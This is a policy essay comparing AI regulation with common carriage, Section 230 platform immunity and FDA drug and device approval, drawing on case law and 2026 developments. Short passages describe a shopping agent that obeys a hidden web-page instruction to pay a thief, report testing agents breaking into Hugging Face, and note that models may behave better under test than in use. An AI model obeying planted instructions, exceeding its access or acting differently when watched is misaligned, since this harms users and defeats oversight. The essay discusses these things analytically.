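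Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, made the same case in May, citing the duties of railways, telegraphs and telephones. As FCC chairman, Wheeler put broadband under Title II in 2015. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) would extend non-discrimination to computing power as well as models. Ramzanali and Rajan describe one instance of discrimination that the Federal Trade Commission found in cloud computing, where a large provider gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve an AI developer it had partnered with.

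Few of these writers want to bring back price control. The neutrality draft would let companies charge what they like as long as they publish their prices and treat similar customers alike. Matt Huber and Holly Buck went further in the magazine *Jacobin* in July 2025, arguing that governments could regulate large AI systems as utilities and require "reasonable rates". That would revive the part of common carriage that telephone regulators spent decades dismantling. It would also be hard to administer, because a regulator bases a utility's prices on its costs, and the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling quickly.

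### Serving all comers

A telephone company can serve everybody partly because it does not need to understand what callers say. An AI model has to process a request to answer it, and its developer can train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. Common carriage restricts differences in treatment between customers, so it is compatible with a refusal that applies to all of them, just as a railway could refuse badly packed explosives from anyone.

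Safety is harder to reconcile with a common carrier's duty to serve customers without undue preference when it depends on who is asking. A security firm needs to know how to exploit a flaw in a hospital's software to fix it, and a criminal would ask the same question. Suppose a developer gives its most dangerous model only to ten security firms it has vetted. An eleventh firm could complain of an undue preference, and the developer would reply that vetted and unvetted firms are not similarly situated. An agency or court would then have to decide whether the vetting was about safety or about keeping out a competitor, and the developer would know far more about the risk than the agency or court did.

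Railways had a similar dispute in 2009, when Union Pacific asked to be excused from quoting rates for some long-distance shipments of chlorine, which can kill many people if a tank car leaks. It argued that the customers had closer suppliers. The Surface Transportation Board refused because other federal agencies already regulated the safety of such cargo, so a railway that followed their rules had to carry it. That reasoning depends on a competent safety regulator, and in 2026 Congress was still debating whether to create one for frontier AI.

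The order in which lawmakers adopt the rules therefore matters. The Brookings proposal would require non-discriminatory access first and add safety evaluation and auditing later, on the grounds that nobody can audit a system they cannot reach. But an auditor can get access without every customer getting it. The proposal also makes access subject to "national security and safety protections", but until someone writes those protections, a developer would have to guess which refusals were lawful.

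Ramzanali and Rajan intend exceptions for misuse, security risks and foreign adversaries. Their sample text is clear on foreign adversaries, but the misuse clause is poorly drafted. It provides that nothing in the section requires a company to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses companies from guarding against misuse, when it was apparently meant to let them refuse service to prevent it. The error is easy to fix in a sample bill, but after enactment, under *Loper Bright*, an agency could no longer count on judges to accept its corrected reading.

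The duty would also not cover any model that a developer kept to itself, for example to use in its own research. Common carriage has always applied to businesses that hold themselves out to the public, and the draft covers only companies that "offer" a foundation model. A strict duty to serve could even encourage developers to keep powerful models private, because they could then avoid having to sell them to rivals.

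## Platform immunity from bookshops to chatbots

The 1996 act that separated telecommunications services from information services also added Section 230 to the Communications Act. Section 230 shields online services from liability for what their users post. Before 1996, courts had compared online services with much older businesses and reached opposite conclusions about their liability.

### Bookshops, libraries and newspapers

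A newspaper that prints a libel is liable for it along with the writer, because its editors choose what to print. A bookshop usually isn't, unless the owner knew what the book contained. The US Supreme Court gave the main reason in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it an offence to keep an obscene book for sale, even if the bookseller didn't know what was in it. The Court struck down the ordinance because under it booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones.

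In 1991 a federal court applied similar reasoning to CompuServe, an early online service. A company called Cubby had sued over a newsletter that CompuServe carried but had not seen before it went online. The judge compared CompuServe to a library or newsstand and ruled in its favour. Four years later a New York court treated a rival service, Prodigy, as a publisher after an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as suitable for families, so it screened posts for offensive language and had people enforce its guidelines. The court held that this editorial control made Prodigy liable for the user's post.

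Together the rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate at all. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 in response. One clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, which dealt directly with Prodigy's problem. Under a broader clause, no service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, told the Senate that some critics consider the broader clause unnecessary because courts could have worked out the rules for users' posts case by case.

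The clause did not mention distributors such as bookshops. In 1995 someone posted adverts on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The adverts gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, and he was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advert after he complained, but others appeared. Zeran argued that AOL was liable once it had been warned, as a bookshop would be.

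A federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that Section 230 protects distributors as well as publishers, because a distributor is one kind of publisher. The judges reasoned that a service facing many complaints would otherwise delete whatever anyone objected to. Other appeals courts adopted the ruling. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that courts had read the statute too broadly, but the Supreme Court has not overturned *Zeran*.

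### What the statute covers

The U.S. Code's *47 USCS § 230* defines two roles. An "interactive computer service" is "any information service, system, or access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a server. This covers nearly every website and probably a chatbot. An "information content provider" is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A company can have both roles, but it is immune only for information from *another* content provider. A company that helps create a statement is not immune for that statement, even if a user did part of the work.

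Courts have to decide how much help counts as "development". If choosing a typeface counted, hardly any website would have immunity, so many courts ask whether the company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives several examples. The flat-sharing site Roommates.com was immune for what users typed into an open text box, but not for a search system that filtered listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. Google was immune when an entry in its search results wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a child indecency case, because it had only removed spaces and changed fonts. A company that paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records and then sold the records was not immune.

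Suppose a dentist finds a false statement online that she was once convicted of fraud.

| Where the statement appears | Who supplied it | Is the company immune? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's post on a social network | The patient | Yes, even after the dentist complains |
| The same post, placed high in other users' feeds by an algorithm | The patient wrote it, and the platform chose where to show it | Usually, but courts disagree |
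| An AI summary above a list of search results | Websites supplied the material, and the search company's model wrote the sentence | More likely if the summary repeats a website's claim than if it invents one |
| A chatbot's own answer | The developer's model, in response to a user's prompt | Probably not |

A post can stay in the first row even if a user made it with AI. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reports that a federal judge ruled against a California law requiring platforms to remove faked election videos, because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for users' posts. A single page can contain content from two rows. Lawfare points out that X hosts a user's video of a war, but if someone asks X's chatbot, Grok, whether the video is real, the answer is new information from X itself.

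A German court has applied German law to a case like the one in the third row. It found that Google's AI summaries had associated two Munich publishers with scams by confusing them with other companies, and that none of the linked pages made that association. According to Techdirt's *liability*, a collection of posts on the subject, the court therefore treated the summaries as Google's own content and temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims.

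A chatbot's answer is hard to classify under Section 230. One commentator quoted by the Congressional Research Service argued in 2023 that ChatGPT was "entirely driven by third-party input", since it answered users' prompts with patterns learned from public text. Two trial courts had given search engines immunity for automatically suggested search terms, and a language model also predicts the next words. But a model can produce an accusation that nobody has made. According to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Cox said in 2023 that Section 230 would be no defence for content ChatGPT creates. Courts do not have to follow him, just as the court in the telephone case did not follow Lord Kelvin, but the word "another" in the statute supports his reading.

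### Ranked feeds

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court left open whether platform immunity covers algorithmic recommendations. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, argued that YouTube was responsible for recommending Islamic State videos, even if it was not responsible for hosting them. The Court had just ruled in a similar case against Twitter that such facts did not amount to aiding terrorism, so the claim would have failed with or without immunity. At oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a poem written by AI would go beyond selecting or digesting other people's content, and so would not be protected.

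A year later, the Third Circuit ruled against the platform in *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok's algorithm had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves, and she died trying it. TikTok argued that a user had made the video. But the Supreme Court had recently said that a platform's choices about what to display can be its own protected expression, and the Third Circuit concluded from this that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Nylah's mother could sue over them.

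Other courts disagreed, as Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit applied the immunity to claims that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A New York appeals court reached the same result in a case about a mass shooting in Buffalo and warned that denying immunity would mean effectively unlimited liability. A parent may therefore be able to sue in the Third Circuit over a recommendation that would be immune in the Fourth.

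### From publisher to manufacturer

Lawyers found a way around the immunity without courts having to narrow it, by suing over a product's design. Snapchat once had a filter that displayed a user's speed. Three young men died in a car that had been travelling at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Their parents argued that Snap had designed a dangerous product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead, because Snap could have met its duty to design a safe product without editing anything its users said.

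Thousands of families have since made similar arguments about social media addiction, blaming features such as endless scrolling. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The argument has some force, because endless scrolling depends on having content to scroll through.

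In August the Ninth Circuit made the immunity less valuable even where it applies. Meta wanted to appeal immediately against a ruling that let parts of a suit by California and other states proceed. Defendants normally have to wait until the case is over, but they can appeal sooner if they claim an immunity from trial itself, such as the one for government officials. According to the Daily Journal, the judges held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, so Meta had to wait.

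The ruling matters most to small companies. Suppose a hobby forum is certain to win a defamation case eventually, but would spend $300,000 on lawyers to do so. It would be better off paying $200,000 to settle, or deleting the post as soon as someone threatened to sue. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision for this reason on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

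Large companies have also settled. Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal* describes a $17.1 billion agreement with 29 states that includes changes to Facebook and Instagram. Meta settled with a plaintiff during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, and Snap did the same soon after. These deals set no precedent, but they have changed what the companies do more than most court rulings have.

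### Chatbots in court

In the first major chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused "at least for now" to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025). She also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed only a claim for deliberately causing emotional distress. Character.AI later settled.

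Courts have applied ordinary defamation law to chatbots' false statements. ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because no reasonable reader would have taken the statement as fact given ChatGPT's warnings, and partly because OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false statements by its chatbot Bard accusing him of sexual assault. She acknowledged that the technology was new but relied on existing defamation precedents at this stage of the case, according to Claims Journal (2026).

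The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI replied that Raine had misused the product and that Section 230 blocked the family's claims (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). In February 2026 a California judge grouped the case with at least eight others under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

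In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has contributed to suicides and mass shootings. Quinn Emanuel's survey of the first chatbot cases found that most had gone ahead without depending on Section 230. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), published two months later, overstates these early rulings when it says that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI mainly argued in September that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

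Developers may have a tactical reason not to claim the immunity. A developer that defends a chatbot's words as its own protected speech cannot easily argue in the same case that they came from somebody else. The Third Circuit ruled against TikTok on much the same reasoning.

In cases about advertising, judges have come closer to deciding who creates AI content. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of scam adverts said that Meta's AI tools had written or illustrated some of them. The court found it plausible that text or images chosen entirely by the algorithm were Meta's own creation, a finding that Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call unprecedented. The judge was only deciding whether the case could continue, and other courts do not have to follow the ruling. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* that another Californian judge dismissed a similar suit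 in March 2026 because the victims had not alleged that Meta helped to create the adverts.

### Why Congress has hardly changed the statute

Congress has made one major exception to Section 230 since 1996: FOSTA, a 2018 law that ended platforms' immunity from some claims about sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal adverts within days of the vote, and sex workers said they had lost safer ways to find and screen clients. Government auditors found in 2021 that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once. Defenders of the immunity now cite this experience to argue against further exceptions.

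Many politicians in both parties dislike Section 230, but they want different things from a replacement. Democrats have mostly complained that platforms leave up too much harmful material, and Republicans that they take down too much conservative speech. In 2020 Joe Biden and Donald Trump both called for the law's repeal. That December Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it left Section 230 in place, and Congress overrode the veto.

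The immunity also has supporters beyond the largest companies. Wikipedia, small forums and newspapers with comment sections rely on it, and it protects individual users who forward other people's messages. Carson argues that Section 230 was a "meta-law", which settled who would govern the internet rather than how, and that the first such law "often becomes the last major law" because it gives some groups the power to resist correction. The immunity helped platforms grow, and they could then spend more on defending it. It also kept many disputes out of court, so judges developed little law that could have replaced it, and a legislator who proposes repeal cannot say with confidence what rules would follow. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, add that the First Amendment would still block some claims after repeal, though probably fewer than the immunity does.

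Bills about AI have met the same obstacles. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to remove the immunity for claims involving generative AI. Hawley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. According to the American Action Forum, critics said that making AI companies liable for their models' outputs would harm American innovation and competitiveness. In March 2026 Carson urged the Senate to pass a newer bill by Hawley and Richard Durbin, which would make clear that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. Other proposals go further, such as the *Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), which would set an expiry date for Section 230 to force Congress to write something new. In August 2026, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) still described reform and repeal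 as talk, and complained that the courts had been gradually weakening the law for three or four years.

### How far the old category stretched

For websites that host other people's words, the history strongly supports the view that early rules bind later governance. One early American appellate ruling settled the meaning of a short clause, and judges then applied it to search engines and social networks that did not exist when Congress wrote it. Europe chose differently at about the same time. Under a directive of 2000, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly, which is close to the rule that Zeran, the plaintiff in the American case, wanted. The EU kept that principle in its Digital Services Act of 2022, so the two systems still differ after more than two decades. Stronger American protection for free speech may explain part of the difference.

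Chatbots so far fit the opposing view better. Judges could have extended the immunity by treating a language model as elaborate autocomplete, but the leading cases have proceeded on other grounds. The wording gives judges a reason not to extend it, because the immunity covers only information from "another" provider. The evidence is still thin, since few courts have had to rule on the question and OpenAI's argument in the Raine case could still succeed.

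Older law will still apply to chatbots even if the immunity never does. Judges have turned to product liability, which descends from cases like MacPherson v. Buick, and to defamation law, which is older still. Product liability also has a boundary that resembles the old one, between a chatbot's design and the ideas it expresses. A plaintiff who blames the design has a better chance than one who blames the ideas, so lawyers now argue about whether a sentence that encouraged a suicide was a design defect or an idea.

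### Agents that act

An AI agent can spend money, delete files or break into a computer. Section 230 only stops courts from treating a company as the publisher or speaker of information, so it has little bearing on most of these acts. If an agent empties a customer's bank account by mistake, the bank and the developer will argue about negligence and contracts.

The immunity could still matter when an agent acts on text that someone else wrote. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to send money to a thief, and a shopping agent obeys it. The developer could say that the harmful information came from another content provider. The customer would reply, as the parents did in *Lemmon*, that the product was badly designed, in this case because the agent followed instructions from third parties. The customer has the better argument, since the developer could have made the agent ignore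 such instructions without removing anything from the web.

Hacking law raises a similar question about who is responsible. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal hacking statute a person, not the software agent, gains access to a computer. Techdirt's *negligence*, another collection of posts, explains that the hard part is deciding which person. The user chose the goal, but the developer built a system that may have chosen the method. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI repository Hugging Face during testing. A developer in that position has no outside customer to blame and can hardly present itself as a host.

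The old categories might apply again as AI agents become more independent. In July 2026, officials in Delaware proposed a new legal form that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously by AI, according to Claims Journal. Section 230 defines an information content provider as any "person or entity". If an AI system became a legal person, the company that hosted it could argue that the system's statements came from "another" provider. Congress chose the word "another" to separate a website from its users, and courts would have to decide whether it also separates a developer from its own AI.

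## Drug approval, medical software and AI models

Section 230 protects companies from some lawsuits after harm has occurred. American drug law applies much earlier, because a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted evidence that it is safe and effective. Congress built this system, the best-known example of approval regulation, for medicines and later adapted it for medical devices. The FDA now applies the device rules to AI software. In May 2026 a White House adviser suggested that AI models should go through a similar process.

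### Two disasters and three statutes

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 required drug makers to list certain dangerous ingredients, such as morphine and alcohol, and let officials seize a product if its label was false, but it did not require anyone to test a drug. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a worthless cancer treatment, that the act covered false statements about what a medicine contained but not about what it could cure. Congress banned false claims about cures the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud.

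In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and added raspberry flavouring. No law required a safety test, and the company did none. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, about a third of them children. FDA inspectors had a legal basis to seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

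Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could usually start selling it.

Thalidomide showed how risky that default was. A German company began selling the sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. She had still not approved the drug when the German company withdrew it in November 1961. About 20,000 Americans still received thalidomide, because companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for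 research with almost no supervision.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 closed both gaps by requiring companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug and to notify the agency before testing one on people. They also required proof from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug works. Thalidomide had not raised that question, since it was an effective sedative. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high prices and useless medicines since 1959, and his stalled bill won enough votes to pass after the thalidomide disaster. When the FDA applied the new standard to about 3,400 products that had reached the market since 1938, it found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

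The rules Congress can impose after a disaster also depend on the available science. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that drug regulation relied on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Congress could hardly have required well-controlled trials in 1906, when few researchers knew how to run them.

### How approval works

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. Many laws give the regulator only one of these two powers. Some require a developer to report its test results but don't let the regulator stop it from going ahead. Others require a shop to pay for a licence, usually without any tests.

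A new drug in the United States goes through six stages:

1. The company tests the drug on animals and tells the FDA that it wants to begin human trials. It may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
2. In Phase I, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose.
3. In Phase II, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives the first real evidence of whether it works.
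4. In Phase III, hundreds or thousands of patients take either the drug or a comparison, often a placebo.
5. The company submits its data. The FDA aims to decide on most standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and on urgent ones within six.
6. If the FDA approves the drug, it does so for particular uses and with an agreed label. It can later demand more studies, change the label or withdraw the approval.

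The company has the burden of proof at every stage before sale. In 1906 officials had to show that a medicine broke the law, whereas now a drug with inconclusive evidence stays off the market. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost comes from the trials, not the FDA's decision. Companies also have a strong reason to behave well in front of the FDA, because their future profits depend on drugs it has not yet approved.

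Oversight is much weaker after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the agency's power drops significantly once a product is on sale.

A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a useful one from patients. Suppose early trials make officials 80 percent confident in a drug, and another year of trials would show whether they are right. If they are, the drug will save 1,000 lives a year, and if not, it will kill 4,000 people before anyone stops it. Waiting would lose an expected 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 lives, and approving at once would lose 0.2 × 4,000 = 800, so at 80 percent confidence the expected losses are equal. In general, the break-even confidence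 is H/(B + H), where B is the benefit lost through delay and H is the harm from a mistaken approval.

Critics of the FDA think it weighs these mistakes unequally. People blame officials for deaths from a bad drug but seldom for deaths from a delay, so officials behave as if H were larger than it is. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, calls the result an "invisible graveyard". Its main example is beta blockers, a class of heart drugs that reached Americans years after Europeans, a delay estimated to have caused thousands of deaths a year. But the FDA also sometimes approves drugs it shouldn't. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale from 1999 to 2004, and one of the agency's scientists estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

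### From drugs to devices

The 1938 act also covered medical devices, but it did not require approval for them. The FDA sometimes got around this by calling a device a drug. In 1969 the Supreme Court let it do so for a paper disc soaked in antibiotic, which laboratories used to test which drug would work against a patient's infection. The disc never touched a patient, but the Court held that Congress had meant the definition of a drug to be broad. The English court that treated a telephone as a telegraph had reasoned in a similar way.

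Regulators could not stretch the definition of a drug to cover every medical device. From 1971 more than two million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections and several deaths. Congress then passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sorted devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in the lowest class. Devices in the highest class, such as pacemakers, generally need approval based on clinical evidence, much as drugs do.

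Thousands of devices were already on sale, and requiring full approval for every new one would have protected their makers from competition. Congress therefore included an easier route, known as 510(k) after a section of the act. A company notifies the FDA and shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. In 1996 the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full approval and 20 on a 510(k) review.

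Once the FDA clears a device, it can serve as a predicate, the device with which a later one is compared. Small differences can add up, because each company compares its product with a recent one and nobody has to compare the last device with the first. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one artificial hip back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Its maker, DePuy, had not needed a clinical trial to sell it, and recalled it in 2010 after unusually many patients had to have it replaced.

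A year later, an Institute of Medicine committee that had studied the route at the FDA's request concluded that it could not assure safety and recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept it. By then manufacturers had based thousands of products on earlier clearances, and Bell expects a rule to be hard to change once it is embedded in this way.

### Software as a descendant of hardware

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, showed that a review based on equivalence can miss risks in software. It reached the American market because of its similarity to earlier machines, but it used software in place of their physical safety locks. Between 1985 and 1987, software errors contributed to massive radiation overdoses in at least six patients, several of whom died.

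Most medical AI still goes through 510(k). The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on September 5, 2026, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 percent) had gone through 510(k), 40 through a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and 21 through full approval. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted only ten AI devices in the first decade after 1995, but 253 in 2024 alone. The share that used 510(k) was also 96 percent among the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, according to a study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

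Some of these predicate chains begin with products that contained no AI. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the devices' task also often changed along the chain. Few recalls might have involved the AI itself, so the evidence of a safety gap comes more from how the devices are cleared than from how they have performed since.

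Congress has made one important change to the route to suit software. A company that significantly alters a device normally has to file again. That is reasonable for a hip implant but awkward for a program that its maker wants to retrain every few months. Since December 2022 the law has let the FDA authorise a plan for future changes. The plan must describe the intended changes, the tests each one must pass, and the risks.

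Suppose a program finds collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might allow the company to retrain it on images from new scanners, test it on a fixed set of X-rays it has never seen, and release the update only if it misses no more cases than before. The company could then update the program without asking the FDA again. Teaching it to find tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new submission. The FDA thus approves both the product and a procedure for changing it. A compute threshold does not provide for such a procedure.

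### A board exam for generative AI

No device on the FDA's list used generative AI as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. People still ask chatbots about their symptoms, which the law allows because device regulation depends on a product's intended use. A program sold to diagnose skin cancer is a device, but a general chatbot that can answer questions about a mole may not be if its developer doesn't market it for diagnosis. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is looking more closely at generative AI as such consumer tools spread.

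In a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, the FDA considered a "competency assessment" for generative AI medical devices, loosely based on the way doctors train. It did so because ordinary software tests assume a limited range of inputs and fixed outputs, and nobody can test everything a patient might type. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), a system would first take an exam on clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and the ability to perform well across different patient groups. It would then face tests closer to practice. In the most demanding version, it would run alongside doctors in a real clinic without affecting anyone's care.

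The standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, since a system's accuracy may drift as patients or the underlying model change. Passing an exam is probably the easier part of gaining approval. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, but three years later the FDA had not authorised a device built on that kind of model.

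In effect, the paper borrows from a second template, the licensing of professionals, which is mainly a state responsibility in the United States. It is unclear whether the FDA may use this template. The agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as a basis for discussion and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legislation.

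Two of the other ideas deal with problems that also arise for frontier models. One is to rate risk by both how independently a system acts and how much damage a wrong answer could do. Industry likes this in principle, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), insists that software outside the existing legal definition of a device should stay outside. The other is a master file for foundation models, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists among the subjects of the paper's 26 questions. Suppliers already use such files to give the FDA confidential information that a device maker can rely on without seeing it. An AI developer could do the same for hospitals and start-ups that build on its model.

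According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, because the device rules were meant for commercial products.

### Would approval fit frontier models?

Carpenter and Ezell ask what drug approval takes for granted and whether frontier AI meets those conditions.

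| Condition | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule stays the same after approval | Further training or added tools can change a model's risks |
| Known companies | A sponsor files the application and answers for it | The main developers are known, but many others modify and deploy their models |
| Measurable risks | Doctors have decades of data on harms such as liver damage | The worst harms may have no precedent |
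| Visible testing | Companies register trials and run them with hospitals and outside statisticians | Developers do much of their testing in private and document it unevenly |
| Visible development and sale | Doctors and insurers help to keep unapproved drugs out of ordinary use | Data centres can notice a large training run, but developers could move abroad |

The first condition affects both when a company must apply and how much regulators can learn from a product's use. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If every hospital runs a slightly different version of a model, an accident at one may reveal little about the risk at another. Developing a model is also more dangerous than developing a drug, because a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it, whereas a failed drug goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise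 the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run.

They consider measurement perhaps the most serious obstacle. A common AI safety test is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Like bank stress tests, it covers only scenarios that somebody has imagined. Before 2008, financial regulators ran stress tests on housing finance without testing for a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug molecule, a model may also behave better in a test than in use.

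Under the break-even formula, if a mistaken release could do a thousand times as much harm as a delay, a regulator needs to be 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent, confident before approving a model. A large trial can sometimes give that much confidence about a common side effect, but no set of red-team exercises can give it about a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. A regulator that followed the formula strictly would approve nothing, so in practice it would have to rule out some scenarios by judgement.

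Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out an approval system for AI. Computing providers could help detect unreported training, regulators could learn from reporting laws what to measure, and a small number of developers would be easier to supervise. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. But they recognise that the first catastrophe may leave conditions that are hard to escape, an objection that also applies to the aviation model.

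The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor". It thinks FDA-style rules suit particular applications better than foundation models, because officials can check whether a product works once they know what it is for. It draws several more lessons:

- The FDA made companies produce knowledge about drugs that they would not have gathered otherwise, and AI companies have similarly weak incentives to explain their systems.
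- A company that cannot sell without approval takes the regulator seriously, while a rich technology company can budget for fines.
- Doctors and insurers form a second line of defence, and AI has little that corresponds to them.
- The FDA's reliance on fees from drug companies gives those companies leverage over it.

The institute also wants regulators to ask whether AI systems deliver the benefits their makers promise. Most proposals for regulating frontier models address only danger, so they resemble the 1938 drug law more than the 1962 one. An effectiveness test would be hard to apply to a model with thousands of uses, but without one, a regulator has no estimate of B to compare with H.

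### "Just like an FDA drug"

On May 6, 2026, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said that the White House was studying an order that would let companies release new models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The White House soon backed away from the comparison. According to *Out of Control*, chief of staff Susie Wiles promised that President Trump would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Lennett reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that the White House abruptly postponed a draft order in late May. Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2.

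The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has little in common with drug law.

| Part | Drug approval | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Intended use as a medicine | Hacking ability above a threshold set by a classified test |
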